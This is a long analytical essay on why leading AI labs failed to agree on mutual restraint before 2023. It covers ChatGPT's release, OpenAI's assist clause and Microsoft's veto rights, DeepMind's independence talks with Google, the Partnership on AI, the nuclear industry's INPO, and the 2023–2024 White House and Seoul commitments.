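Holding back may have looked like a smaller sacrifice at the time than it does now. Hardly anyone expected a chatbot to attract millions of users in a few days, and Anthropic, then about a year old, had few people to run a popular product. It also continued to train models. In the online discussion *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one participant ranked a lab's choices by how much they accelerate the field, from least to most: building nothing, building in complete secrecy, building something competitors hear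 about, giving public demonstrations, and selling a product. Anthropic had avoided the last two, but the rumours that reached OpenAI suggest its work was not completely secret.

### The release of ChatGPT

By the autumn of 2022 several labs were keeping chatbots from the general public. Google had announced its LaMDA model in 2021 but let only small groups try it, with restrictions. DeepMind published a paper about its chatbot Sparrow in September 2022 but did not release the chatbot.

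Meta was less cautious than the other labs. In August 2022 it opened a chatbot, BlenderBot 3, to the American public. In November it released Galactica, a model for writing about science, but withdrew it after three days of criticism for producing authoritative-sounding nonsense. Neither launch led the other labs to abandon their caution, perhaps because neither attracted enough users to threaten them.

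Some of the caution had little to do with a race. In December 2022 Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told employees that the company had to move more conservatively than a small start-up because it had more reputation to lose if its chatbot gave wrong answers. A lab that waits for that reason will stop waiting as soon as delay threatens its business more than mistakes do, even if it may look until then as if it is cooperating with its rivals.

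OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It had finished training GPT-4 that August but was still testing it, so it built the chatbot on an older model. *Book review*, which summarises Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, says OpenAI abandoned its usual caution and released ChatGPT hastily because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch a similar product. This is consistent with a February 2023 New York Times report that OpenAI's executives were worried that rivals might upstage them by releasing their own chatbots before GPT-4 was ready.

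If OpenAI's leaders were cautious, the rumour did its damage by lowering their trust in Anthropic. A cautious leader whose trust fell from 80% to 30% would switch from holding back to racing, even though Anthropic had done nothing. In that case, bad information caused the release, and a reliable way to check on Anthropic might have prevented it.

If OpenAI's leaders were ambitious, the rumour affected only when they launched the chatbot. OpenAI intended to sell one eventually, and would have got less attention and fewer customers by launching second. It had waited because it hoped to launch with a better model, so the risk of coming second was a reason to launch with the one it had.

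OpenAI's response to the rumour might distinguish between the two accounts. Its leaders had worked with Anthropic's founders for years and could have called them. A cautious leader would have had a strong reason to ask whether the rumour was true, and there is no public evidence that anyone did. But Anthropic would have had a reason to deny the rumour even if it had been true, so OpenAI might not have believed a denial.

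The following months are slightly more informative. By January it was clear that Anthropic had not launched anything, yet on 1 February OpenAI announced a paid version of ChatGPT. In a safety report published with GPT-4 in March, OpenAI said it had asked expert forecasters how the launch might accelerate competition. They had predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model more quietly would reduce the effect. OpenAI did not wait, but it had already spent more than half a year testing the model, which was a real sacrifice. Google had also responded by March, so it was too late to restore the earlier calm.

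Google's management declared a "code red" in December. The company announced a competing chatbot, Bard, in February and merged DeepMind with Google Brain in April. In a January interview with TIME, Hassabis still advised against moving fast and breaking things. Five months after ChatGPT's release, he told Mallaby, "This is wartime," and said that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn".

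Hassabis's reaction also fits both readings. A cautious leader will stop holding back once a rival does, and Hassabis had kept his lab's chatbot private until then. But Ahmed (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower* that he enjoys a commercial battle, though he also has a "gnawing feeling" that building AGI safely matters far more than the commercial race. He has called for more international cooperation on safety while running one of the fastest labs in the world, and he may be sincere about both.

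ChatGPT's release is modest evidence that OpenAI's leaders cared more about being first than about keeping everyone slow, and much better evidence that the caution of 2022 was fragile. A single false story was enough to end it, because no lab had promised to wait or agreed to tell the others before it stopped waiting.

### Whether the cautious labs sped up the race

Critics argue that the labs most worried about AI did more than anyone else to accelerate it. According to Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, *Empire of AI* (2025), Dario Amodei argued after GPT-2 that OpenAI should build larger language models as fast as possible but delay releasing them, because a long lead would give the lab time to make them safe. For GPT-3 he wanted to use all 10,000 chips in Microsoft's new supercomputer, at a time when researchers considered a few dozen chips a large number. Some colleagues wanted to go more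 gradually.

After GPT-3's success in 2020, researchers at Google and Facebook asked for the resources to build something similar. Hao found that executives at both companies were reluctant to commit fully until ChatGPT appeared. If so, OpenAI's rivals were moving more slowly than they could have, and people who said they wanted time for safety work did not use the chance to slow down. This is perhaps the critics' best evidence, since a cautious leader should respond to a slow rival by slowing down too. But Google's executives doubted that ever-larger models were the way forward, which is different from choosing restraint. Their researchers had still trained a model with 540 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3, by April 2022.

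A participant in the discussion *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* complained that OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs that claimed to care most about safety, were speeding up progress by racing each other. The participant had heard from an Anthropic employee that the company wanted to stay close enough to the front for its research to be relevant, but not at the very front. The post *What could be more topical on the EAF* contends that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave investors and staff the impression that they would not push the frontier, then pushed it with Claude 3 Opus in 2024 without acknowledging a change of policy.

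The critics also object that nobody seriously tried to negotiate. Anthropic had raised about $700 million by mid-2022. A small team working full time on an agreement with OpenAI and Google might have cost a few million dollars a year, less than 1% of that. Even a one-in-fifty chance of success would have justified the expense for anyone who believed that a race endangered humanity. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, gave Axios a simple explanation, "It's power," and said nobody could believe that love of humanity was behind any of this.

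Defenders of the cautious labs reply that dropping out would have left AGI to people who worried less. Some safety problems appear only in the most capable models, so researchers need access to those models. Amodei's race to the top also depends on having a careful lab near the front. Governments listen to such a lab more than they would to one that had dropped out. If a careful lab does not change the pace of the race but makes the winner somewhat safer, its staff are right to stay.

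That last condition is the weak point, because each new competitor does affect the pace. The leaders of almost any lab can also tell themselves that they are more careful than the rest, so all of them can use the argument to stay in the race. The argument also doesn't answer the complaint about negotiation, because a lab can stay at the frontier and still offer to slow down if its rivals do, and its offer will carry more weight if it is ahead. A cautious leader would refuse to stop alone, and the argument justifies that, but it does not explain why nobody asked rivals to slow down together.

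A later case offers some evidence of how rivals respond when one lab holds back. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon blacklisted it. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) reports that rivals accepted the terms Anthropic had rejected, which allowed any lawful use. Anthropic's caution lost it business, which its competitors took. Those competitors may have disagreed with the restrictions on principle, and restricting how models are used is different from slowing their development. Even so, any lab considering a pause had reason to expect that rivals would take advantage of it in the same way.

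### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause alone

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if their abilities outran its safety measures. The promise applied regardless of what competitors did, except in extreme emergencies. In October 2024 Anthropic added that it might relax its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones, since Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk.

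Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause alone in February 2026. It argued that if one developer stopped to make its models safe while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense while competitors were racing ahead. The new policy separates the precautions Anthropic will take by itself from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders judged both that it was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of a catastrophe was significant.

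Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, took this as proof that the earlier promises had been marketing. AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* quotes her saying the company was dropping its "veneer of safety". The timing gives her argument some support. The promise required little of Anthropic in 2023, when no model was close to the limits it set. By February 2026, the models were far more capable and investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, so a pause would have been extremely expensive.

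Anthropic's stated reasoning is still that of a cautious leader in an assurance game. A large lead makes it less risky to hold back first, as does detecting cheating early. The old promise would have bound Anthropic even if it didn't trust its rivals at all, and few leaders in either kind of game would accept that once the stakes were high.

A conditional policy is closer to a mutual restraint agreement than a unilateral promise is, but it leads to restraint only if rivals know what they must do in return and can show that they have done it. When several labs are close together, each can also deny that it is ahead and so avoid having to wait. Four months later, Anthropic called for a coordinated pause that the labs could verify. Nobody is known to have made that kind of proposal before 2023.

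## Lab leaders who could not commit their owners

Before 2023, the heads of DeepMind and OpenAI had limited freedom to commit their labs to restraint. Google owned DeepMind outright, and from 2019 OpenAI relied on Microsoft for money and computing power. A lab leader's promise of restraint meant little if the company behind the lab could overrule it. Anthropic, by contrast, had no parent company to ask for permission when it called for a coordinated pause in 2026.

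### How an owner weakens a promise

A lab's owner can refuse to let it sign an agreement. The owner can also let the lab sign while the terms require little, then change its mind when a finished model is worth billions. To get out of the agreement, it could replace the lab's head, withhold computing power or give the work to another team. A rival therefore has to judge whether the owner will still consent to it years later.

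Suppose a rival is 90% sure that a lab's head is sincere, but sees a 10% chance each year that the owner will overrule the head. The rival would then put the chance of the promise lasting one year at 81%, three years at 66%, and five years at 53%. The three-year figure is just below the 67% trust threshold in the original two-lab example, so the rival might join a one-year pause with this lab but not a lasting limit.

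An owner's promise can also be stronger than a lab leader's. Google's signature would have bound both DeepMind and Google Brain, while Demis Hassabis could speak only for DeepMind. But the people most worried about a race could not sign for the companies funding it. DeepMind's founders spent about six years trying to change that.

### DeepMind's talks with Google

DeepMind's founders had set conditions when they sold the company in 2014. The Economist's magazine *1843* reported in 2019 that both sides had signed an agreement giving an ethics board control of any AGI DeepMind built. But the safety board met only once, at SpaceX in 2015, so the founders looked for protection in the company's structure.

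Google reorganised that year under a new parent company, Alphabet, which allowed ventures outside the main business to operate separately. DeepMind's leaders used this opening to begin negotiating for more independence, an effort known as Project Mario, which Sebastian Mallaby describes in his history of the lab. They proposed a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independent members.

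If that board had decided by simple majority, neither company could have won a vote without at least two of the independent members. This would have made a promise from DeepMind more believable. If each independent member had a 70% chance of supporting restraint, whatever the other two did, at least two would support it 78% of the time. A rival that was 90% sure DeepMind's own three members would support restraint could then be about 71% confident in the promise, which is above the threshold. If Google alone decided, and the rival thought it 50% likely to agree, that confidence would fall to 45%.

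By 2016 the talks had produced a term sheet, an outline of a deal that the parties usually still have to turn into a contract. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, reasonably objected that AI was central to Google's products. That July, Google announced that DeepMind's software had cut the energy used to cool its data centres by up to 40%. As DeepMind became more useful, Google had more to lose by letting it go. In December 2019 Pichai also took over from Larry Page as head of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

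DeepMind's leaders also planned to raise $5 billion from outside investors, and Reid Hoffman, who had helped to fund OpenAI, pledged $1 billion. Andrej Karpathy estimated that by early 2018 DeepMind was spending up to $500 million a year, not counting computing. At that rate, $5 billion would have lasted about ten years. But Google owned the company and did not have to sell. Without its consent, the founders could only have left, rehired as many of their staff as possible and started again without Google's computers or DeepMind's existing software. The plan was probably more useful as a threat in negotiations than as a way to leave Google.

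In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that the talks had ended. According to the newspaper, DeepMind's leaders had told staff about the planned separation at a retreat in Scotland in 2017. They later sought to make DeepMind a company limited by guarantee, a British legal form without shareholders that charities often use. Alphabet would have kept funding DeepMind in exchange for an exclusive licence to its technology, on condition that Alphabet did not use the technology for weapons or surveillance. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the negotiations were over. DeepMind remained part of Google, and a panel of mostly senior Google executives would review the ethics of its work.

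DeepMind's talks with Google were about who would control DeepMind's technology, and no rival lab took part. A deal would not have required DeepMind to slow down, and Alphabet's licence might have made it hard to keep a finished model off the market. The talks are still the best evidence of Google's attitude to sharing control, because Google refused an arrangement that would have given it a third of the votes. It would have had even more reason to reject an agreement with OpenAI, because that would have given a competitor some influence over DeepMind's pace.

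Most outsiders learned of the dispute years later, so it can't be why OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind in 2015. The founders assumed, correctly, that Google would control whatever DeepMind built.

After 2021 Hassabis had to rely on his personal influence inside Google. That influence grew when Google put him in charge of its merged AI lab in 2023, but it had limits. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a 2026 commentary, reports that Google agreed to let the US military use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons. The researcher Alex Turner had tried to prevent the deal and resigned. The commentary treats the deal as a betrayal of the terms on which Hassabis sold DeepMind. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 to become the lab's chairman. A rival who had relied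 on his word would then have had to ask whether his successor felt bound by it.

### What the assist clause promised

OpenAI was a non-profit with no owner when it published its charter in April 2018, so its leaders could make a promise that Hassabis could not. In the charter, OpenAI said it was concerned that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. It therefore promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that "comes close to building AGI before we do". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

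Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, was the clause's main known advocate. Tech Brew, summarising an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, says that his private notes show that he pushed for it, and that under it OpenAI would have given its resources to the rival.

The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman shows why such a promise might help, because a leader with a larger lead can choose a higher safety level. At maximum enmity, a leader that is 0.1 ahead of the second team chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the risk of disaster is 90%. If the second team joins the leader and the third is 0.5 behind, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.5, which reduces the risk to 50%.

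For the leader to slow down, however, it must know in advance that the second team will stop competing. OpenAI's wording gave a rival little to rely on:

- OpenAI did not define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious", or name anyone outside the company who could decide whether a project qualified. Founders who did not trust Google with AGI could easily have decided that DeepMind did not qualify.
- The trigger depended on a forecast of a rival's progress, which the rival would probably keep secret.
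- "Assisting" might mean anything from sharing safety research to handing over staff and computers.
- Two labs that were almost level could each deny that the other was going to get there first, so the clause was least likely to apply in the closest races.

The charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition was clearer than the other terms, but people could still disagree about whether a lab was two years away from AGI.

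The promise was also one-sided, since DeepMind did not have to slow down, share anything or promise the same in return. OpenAI could keep working at full speed until the trigger. A leader might have treated the clause as a reason to go faster, since the first lab to come close would receive the others' help. If two labs had each made the promise, they would have had to consider how antitrust law treats competitors that agree to stop competing.

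### Microsoft's power to block a merger

In 2019 OpenAI negotiated its first $1 billion from Microsoft. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker found that Amodei gave Sam Altman a ranked list of safety demands for the deal, with preserving the assist clause at the top. In their account, quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI #16*, Altman agreed to the demand, but in June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. Altman denied that the provision existed when Amodei confronted him. Amodei read it aloud and eventually made another colleague confirm it to Altman directly. Altman told the magazine that he did not remember this.

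Amodei was running a competitor by the time the article appeared, and much of the story comes from his notes and recollections. But court filings confirm that Microsoft had the power. An internal OpenAI memo of June 2019, described by GeekWire, gave Microsoft approval rights over "Major Decisions", which included changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. These needed approval from a majority of the limited partners, the outside investors in the new for-profit company, weighted by contribution. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so none could pass without its approval. The memo doesn't show what Altman knew or what he told Amodei.

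Large investors often ask for this kind of right, and Microsoft may never have thought about the assist clause. But it had a strong reason to use the right. That same month its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote in an email that he had become "very, very worried" when he compared Microsoft's ability to train models with Google's. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, forwarded the email to his finance chief to explain why he wanted to invest in OpenAI. Microsoft was paying OpenAI to help it catch up with Google, so it would have been unlikely to agree to a merger that handed OpenAI's work to DeepMind, the project then most likely to come close to AGI first.

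Amodei's "eighty per cent" is a judgement about the whole charter, but the provision did not block everything in the assist clause. OpenAI had promised to stop competing and to assist, and it could have done some of that without merging, for example by ending its largest training runs or sending researchers to help with safety tests. But if OpenAI had stopped competing, it would have had little to sell and would soon have needed Microsoft's help to pay its staff.

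Microsoft's influence went beyond its formal rights. It had no seat on OpenAI's non-profit board, which did not consult it before dismissing Altman in November 2023. Within about a day, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary to take in Altman and his colleagues. The company put the cost of hiring OpenAI's staff at roughly $25 billion. Nadella and Scott then texted Altman their opinions of possible new directors, rejecting some candidates, and he returned as chief executive five days after his dismissal. The directors had full legal authority to remove him but could not sustain their decision when most employees were ready to leave and Microsoft was ready to hire them.

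A rival considering a pact with OpenAI would therefore have had to ask what Microsoft wanted, whatever the charter promised. Few outsiders could have known about the merger provision before the court filings, but Anthropic's founders did. Amodei had found it himself. His new lab was the kind of project the clause might have obliged OpenAI to help.

### Whether the clause still stands

OpenAI continued to cite the clause after giving Microsoft its approval rights. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in February 2023, presented the clause as part of a structure that would align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

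OpenAI's newer statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), leaves out the commitment to step aside for a safer project. Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further, but he does not say that OpenAI would stop competing. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside for such a project.

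The clause is formally still in force, however. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the company to restructure in 2025, they required the new corporation to adopt the charter as the principles for carrying out its mission. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the restructuring, asked OpenAI in September to confirm that it remained committed to the clause and to describe what it had done to prepare to use it.

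No public record shows OpenAI invoking the clause. The New Yorker suggested that the time to do so had arguably come in June 2025, when Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started", but the clause depends on another project being ahead, and he named none. In October 2026 he presented staff with three ways the race might end, according to 新智元's *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026), a Chinese article based partly on reporting by The Information. In one, the biggest labs would merge or do their research through a single organisation. In another, which two people familiar with the meeting thought he preferred, an international body would enforce safety standards on separate labs. In the third, which he called bad, one company would cut off everyone else's computing power.

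### Agreements that needed no owner's signature

Ownership was a serious obstacle to a merger or a limit on pace, but a much smaller one to shared release standards. Microsoft's reported approval rights did not obviously cover a decision to test a model for longer. OpenAI signed the joint recommendations of June 2022 with two competitors, and Microsoft contributed a supportive comment. Altman also had considerable freedom over timing, as the long testing of GPT-4 suggests. Two of OpenAI's directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, learned from screenshots on Twitter that he had launched ChatGPT. Since he could release a product without telling his board, he could presumably have delayed one without asking Microsoft.

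Hassabis had some freedom too. DeepMind kept its Sparrow chatbot private in 2022, and in earlier years he had given low priority to a financial trading project that might have earned Google money. He could probably have agreed with OpenAI on tests that both labs would run before releasing a chatbot. But the agreement would not have covered Google Brain, which was developing its own powerful language models, because a standard for all of Google needed Google's consent.

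OpenAI's need for money limited how expensive a precaution it could accept. In February 2021 Altman wrote to Microsoft's negotiators that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". The following year, OpenAI's most-cited internal goal was $100 million in revenue, according to notes by Mira Murati, then one of its vice-presidents. Altman had told staff that Nadella and Scott considered this necessary to justify a further investment of up to $10 billion. Missing the target could therefore have cost OpenAI far more in investment than in sales. OpenAI could have afforded a pact that required a few weeks of extra tests, but perhaps not one that delayed its main products by a year.

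An investor with access to a lab's models can also break a standard that the lab respects. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without completing a safety review that it and OpenAI had agreed to require. The New Yorker reported that McCauley, an OpenAI director, heard about the test from an employee as she left a board meeting, after Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. A release standard shared by OpenAI and DeepMind would have had to bind Microsoft as well.

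Later events support the distinction between precautions and pace. The attorneys general required OpenAI's directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when making safety and security decisions. Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee, testified in 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that nobody had pushed back. In September 2026, OpenAI's head of policy said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). Altman said OpenAI would match a commitment by Anthropic on outside evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Google still owned DeepMind, so having a parent company does not rule out this kind of cooperation.

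### Whether Anthropic was freer to commit

Anthropic had no parent company and was a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public purpose against profit. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested about $500 million early on but received non-voting shares. When Anthropic decided not to release Claude in 2022, nobody outside the company could order a release. Anthropic could have promised OpenAI that it would keep waiting, and OpenAI would have had less reason to fear that an owner would break the promise.

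An agreement needs at least two parties that can keep it. OpenAI was independent until 2019, but its most important rival during that time, DeepMind, was owned by Google. By the time Anthropic opened in 2021, Microsoft had acquired its power over OpenAI. From 2014 through the end of 2022, at most one of the five main labs at any time had neither a parent company nor an investor with a known veto. This is a strong explanation for why the labs didn't agree to a binding limit on pace.

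Other lab leaders' inability to commit their owners does not explain why Anthropic made no proposal at all. It could have offered OpenAI a modest agreement on testing and left Altman to find out whether Microsoft objected. Anthropic had no parent company, but it still needed more and more investment to train larger models, and Google bought a stake of about 10% in a late 2022 deal.

Lab leaders also turned down closer ties themselves. Around 2019 OpenAI offered DeepMind a joint venture on advanced AI, and Hassabis declined, according to four people familiar with the episode. The terms are not public, so it is unclear whether the venture would have slowed either lab. Hassabis may have expected Google to refuse, but there is no report that he asked. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors discussed a merger with Anthropic and invited Amodei to replace Altman. He rejected both ideas, according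 to 新智元, which cites earlier reporting by Reuters. He turned down the merger even though he had put the assist clause at the top of his demands four years earlier. However, OpenAI was close to collapse at the time, and Microsoft probably still had the right to block the deal.

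## No body able to convene the labs and hold them to terms

A lab leader with full authority to sign an agreement still needs a text to sign and rivals willing to sign it too. A convener's job is to arrange this, as a body that can bring rivals together, set terms and penalize those that refuse or cheat. Before 2023, no company, charity or government did all of this for the AI labs.

### What a convener supplies

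A lab that proposes talks to its competitors may look weak, or as if it wants to slow them down for its own benefit. An invitation from a third party avoids this, especially if refusing it would anger a government. The convener can also write the first draft, which each lab would rather leave to someone else. In the earlier example, talks were worth starting only if their chance of success was above one in six. If a convener took on 70% of the cost, that threshold would fall to one in twenty.

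A deadline keeps labs from waiting indefinitely to see what the others do, and a public list of signatories lets each lab see who has joined. Labs can sign first without risk if the terms take effect only when every named lab has signed, but complying first is still risky, so the convener also needs a penalty. In the original two-lab example, a lab must be 67% sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. A 2-point penalty for any signatory that races would lower that threshold to 33%.

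DeepMind's safety board brought the right people together at SpaceX in 2015, but it had no draft to discuss and never met again. The Asilomar organisers put draft principles to a vote, but could not penalise anyone who ignored the result.

### The Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI was the closest thing the labs had to a standing convener. DeepMind set it up with Amazon, Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. DeepMind's co-founder described it as a non-profit that would provide a forum for open discussion and formulate best practices (Suleyman, 2016, *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*). Apple soon joined, and by May 2017 OpenAI was also a partner, according to a membership list published by Data & Society (2017), a research institute that joined that month. All the main Western labs that existed at the time therefore belonged to one organisation.

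Some of their senior people also sat on its board. Yann LeCun represented Facebook, Mustafa Suleyman represented DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, took one of the seats for non-profits. Any of them could have raised the idea of a mutual limit at the board's regular meetings.

The rules gave the Partnership little power over its members. Companies and non-profits have equal numbers of directors, according to the Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, and Google and DeepMind share a seat that rotates between them each year. The board approves new members and the overall strategy, but directors do not decide the content of individual projects. This stops companies from suppressing recommendations they dislike. It also means the people best placed to speak for their companies were not on the board to negotiate terms.

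When Baidu became its first Chinese member in 2018, the Partnership on AI said members had to "believe in and endeavor to uphold" a set of general tenets. They made no legally binding promises. Companies paid an annual contribution, which the Partnership would lose if a member objected to a strict rule and left. Baidu left in 2020, citing the fees and its own financial difficulties.

Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned that October after about a year. It had valued the conversations, but wrote that it did not find that the Partnership had "influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". It also complained that members' views differed too radically for them to produce anything it could use. Access Now was not a neutral judge of a body that worked by consensus, because it wanted outright bans on some technologies, such as facial recognition for mass surveillance. Still, it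 had joined to influence companies and had seen the process from inside.

The Partnership on AI did work on safety. It started a working group on safety-critical AI in 2018 and launched a public database of AI failures in 2020, which has since collected more than 1,000 reports. In May 2021 it published advice on releasing risky research, *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, which cites the staged release of GPT-2 as a sign of growing interest in publication norms. The paper recommends that researchers disclose more about possible harms, that research managers review those harms earlier, and that conferences consider them when judging papers, with a separate review for the riskiest work.

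When Meta's researchers released OPT-175B, their copy of GPT-3, in 2022, they used this advice to decide what to disclose and how to do so responsibly, according to the Partnership on AI. OpenAI, which was still withholding GPT-3, could also claim to be following good practice, because the advice covered how to think through a release, not which models were too dangerous to share.

The Partnership on AI's stated goals also left little room for limits on development. Its *About Us* page lists sharing best practices, educating the public, providing a platform for discussion and encouraging socially beneficial uses. It also worked on jobs, fairness and the media, and its membership grew to include broadcasters, universities and human rights groups. Its *Our Partners* page now lists 142 members. A body of that size is badly suited to negotiating a limit that would bind four owners. In 2026, its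 tenth year, the Partnership announced a public tracker of its partners' actions, but it will rely on organisations to report their own progress.

The companies chose this design. They founded the Partnership, paid for much of it and could have asked for a smaller group with inspections. Its weakness therefore came partly from the other obstacles, since companies that saw no urgent danger had no reason to create a body that could discipline them.

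### What governments offered by 2022

Governments could have supplied the authority that the Partnership lacked, but they were working on other problems. In May 2019, 42 countries adopted the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. The principles call for AI to be safe, transparent and accountable, but they are not legally binding. The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 would have been binding, but it sorted systems by their use. It would have required checks on software for hiring or lending, but it did not clearly cover a language model with no fixed purpose. In December 2022 the EU's member governments proposed extending some of the Act's duties to general-purpose AI and settling the details later.

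The draft Act could in principle have served the purpose of a mutual restraint agreement, because a law that binds every lab selling in Europe doesn't depend on labs trusting each other's promises. But it focused on harm to the people on whom companies used AI. Neither the draft Act nor the OECD's text treated competition between frontier labs as a danger in itself, and neither would have limited how fast a lab could train larger models.

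### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear operators gave an industry body much more power over themselves. In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A panel appointed by President Carter recommended creating an industry organisation to raise standards, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year.

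INPO sends teams of its own staff and engineers from other companies to examine each plant. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, in which INPO's then chief executive, Jim Ellis, described the system, INPO was at that time reviewing every US reactor about every two years and had used some 13,000 experts. The head of the company that runs the plant receives the findings in person. The trade publication Reliabilityweb reports that INPO also shows chief executives a ranking of plants from best to worst, in a closed session at a yearly conference.

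The pressure can go beyond embarrassment. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, follow-up can reach a company's board and lead to management changes or a plant shutdown. A poor rating also affects what an operator pays for insurance. When some members challenged INPO during its first five years, senior executives responded with a review that gave it more authority.

INPO is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been asleep on duty. INPO's president then told the board of the plant's owner that management was to blame, and the company's chairman and president both left in 1988. INPO could demand changes beyond the regulations, but the government ordered the shutdown. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, a White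 House commission considered a similar body for the oil industry, and the commission's co-chairman said it would have to supplement strong federal regulation.

The US nuclear industry's record since 1979 is good. The average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns per year of operation in 1980 and fewer than one by 2000. Reactors produced about 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% in 2002. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 history of the industry's reform, judges self-regulation surprisingly successful. But INPO was not the only cause of the improvement. The NRC also tightened its rules over the same period, and operators gained experience. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that deregulation and mergers, which began in the late 1990s, raised reactors' operating performance by about 10%.

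The operators accepted so much scrutiny because they recognised that the actions of any one of them affected all the others, a reason given in both the title of Rees's book and the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. A second accident at the worst plant could have led to the closure of even the best one. Responsible Care also followed a disaster, but the chemical industry had no agency that could close a plant on safety grounds as readily as the NRC could.

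AI labs before 2023 had no equivalent of the Three Mile Island accident or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and they competed more directly than the American electricity companies that formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. Most of those companies had a local monopoly, so they lost no customers by teaching one another their methods, whereas a lab that let rival engineers inspect its models could lose its lead. INPO also never limited how many reactors a company built or how quickly. Its history gives some reason to think labs could agree on shared precautions, but it is not a precedent for limiting the pace of development.

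### From the White House meeting to Seoul

The American government was the first body to convene the labs. On 4 May 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Vice President Kamala Harris and nine other senior officials met Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Sundar Pichai and Satya Nadella at the White House. According to the White House (2023) readout, officials asked the companies to be more open about their systems, to have ways of evaluating them and to protect them from attack. The chief executives agreed only to continue the discussions.

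Seventy-eight days later, on 21 July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a common list of commitments. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the commitments in eight parts. Before major public releases, companies would work with outside experts to test whether models could do dangerous things, such as aid weapons development or copy themselves. They would protect unreleased weights, publish reports on what their models could and could not do, and reward people who found flaws. They would also mark AI-generated images and sound, and research social harms.

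The second commitment was to establish or join a forum for sharing standards and information about risks. Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. Its membership is much narrower than the Partnership on AI's, since only companies that build frontier models can join. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, which is more specific than anything the labs had agreed to before 2023. The agreement does not require them to delay a model because of what they learn.

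The governments of Britain and South Korea convened the next round in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including xAI and China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish a safety framework before a summit in France the following February. Each company would define thresholds at which a model's risk would be intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model whose risk it could not keep below them.

| Arrangement | Date | First signatories or members | Main promises | Limit on pace |
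|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | 21 July 2023 | 7 | Testing before release, security, public reports | None |
| Frontier Model Forum | 26 July 2023 | 4 | Joint research, shared best practice | None |
| Seoul commitments | 21 May 2024 | 16 | A published safety framework with risk thresholds | A stop at thresholds each company sets for itself |

The White House commitments contain nothing that would slow a lab beyond the time needed for tests. Those that mention particular models cover only models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4, so a lab catching up with the leader is exempt from them. The promise to test covers public releases but not models used only inside the company. In the eighth commitment, the companies even promise to support the development of frontier AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

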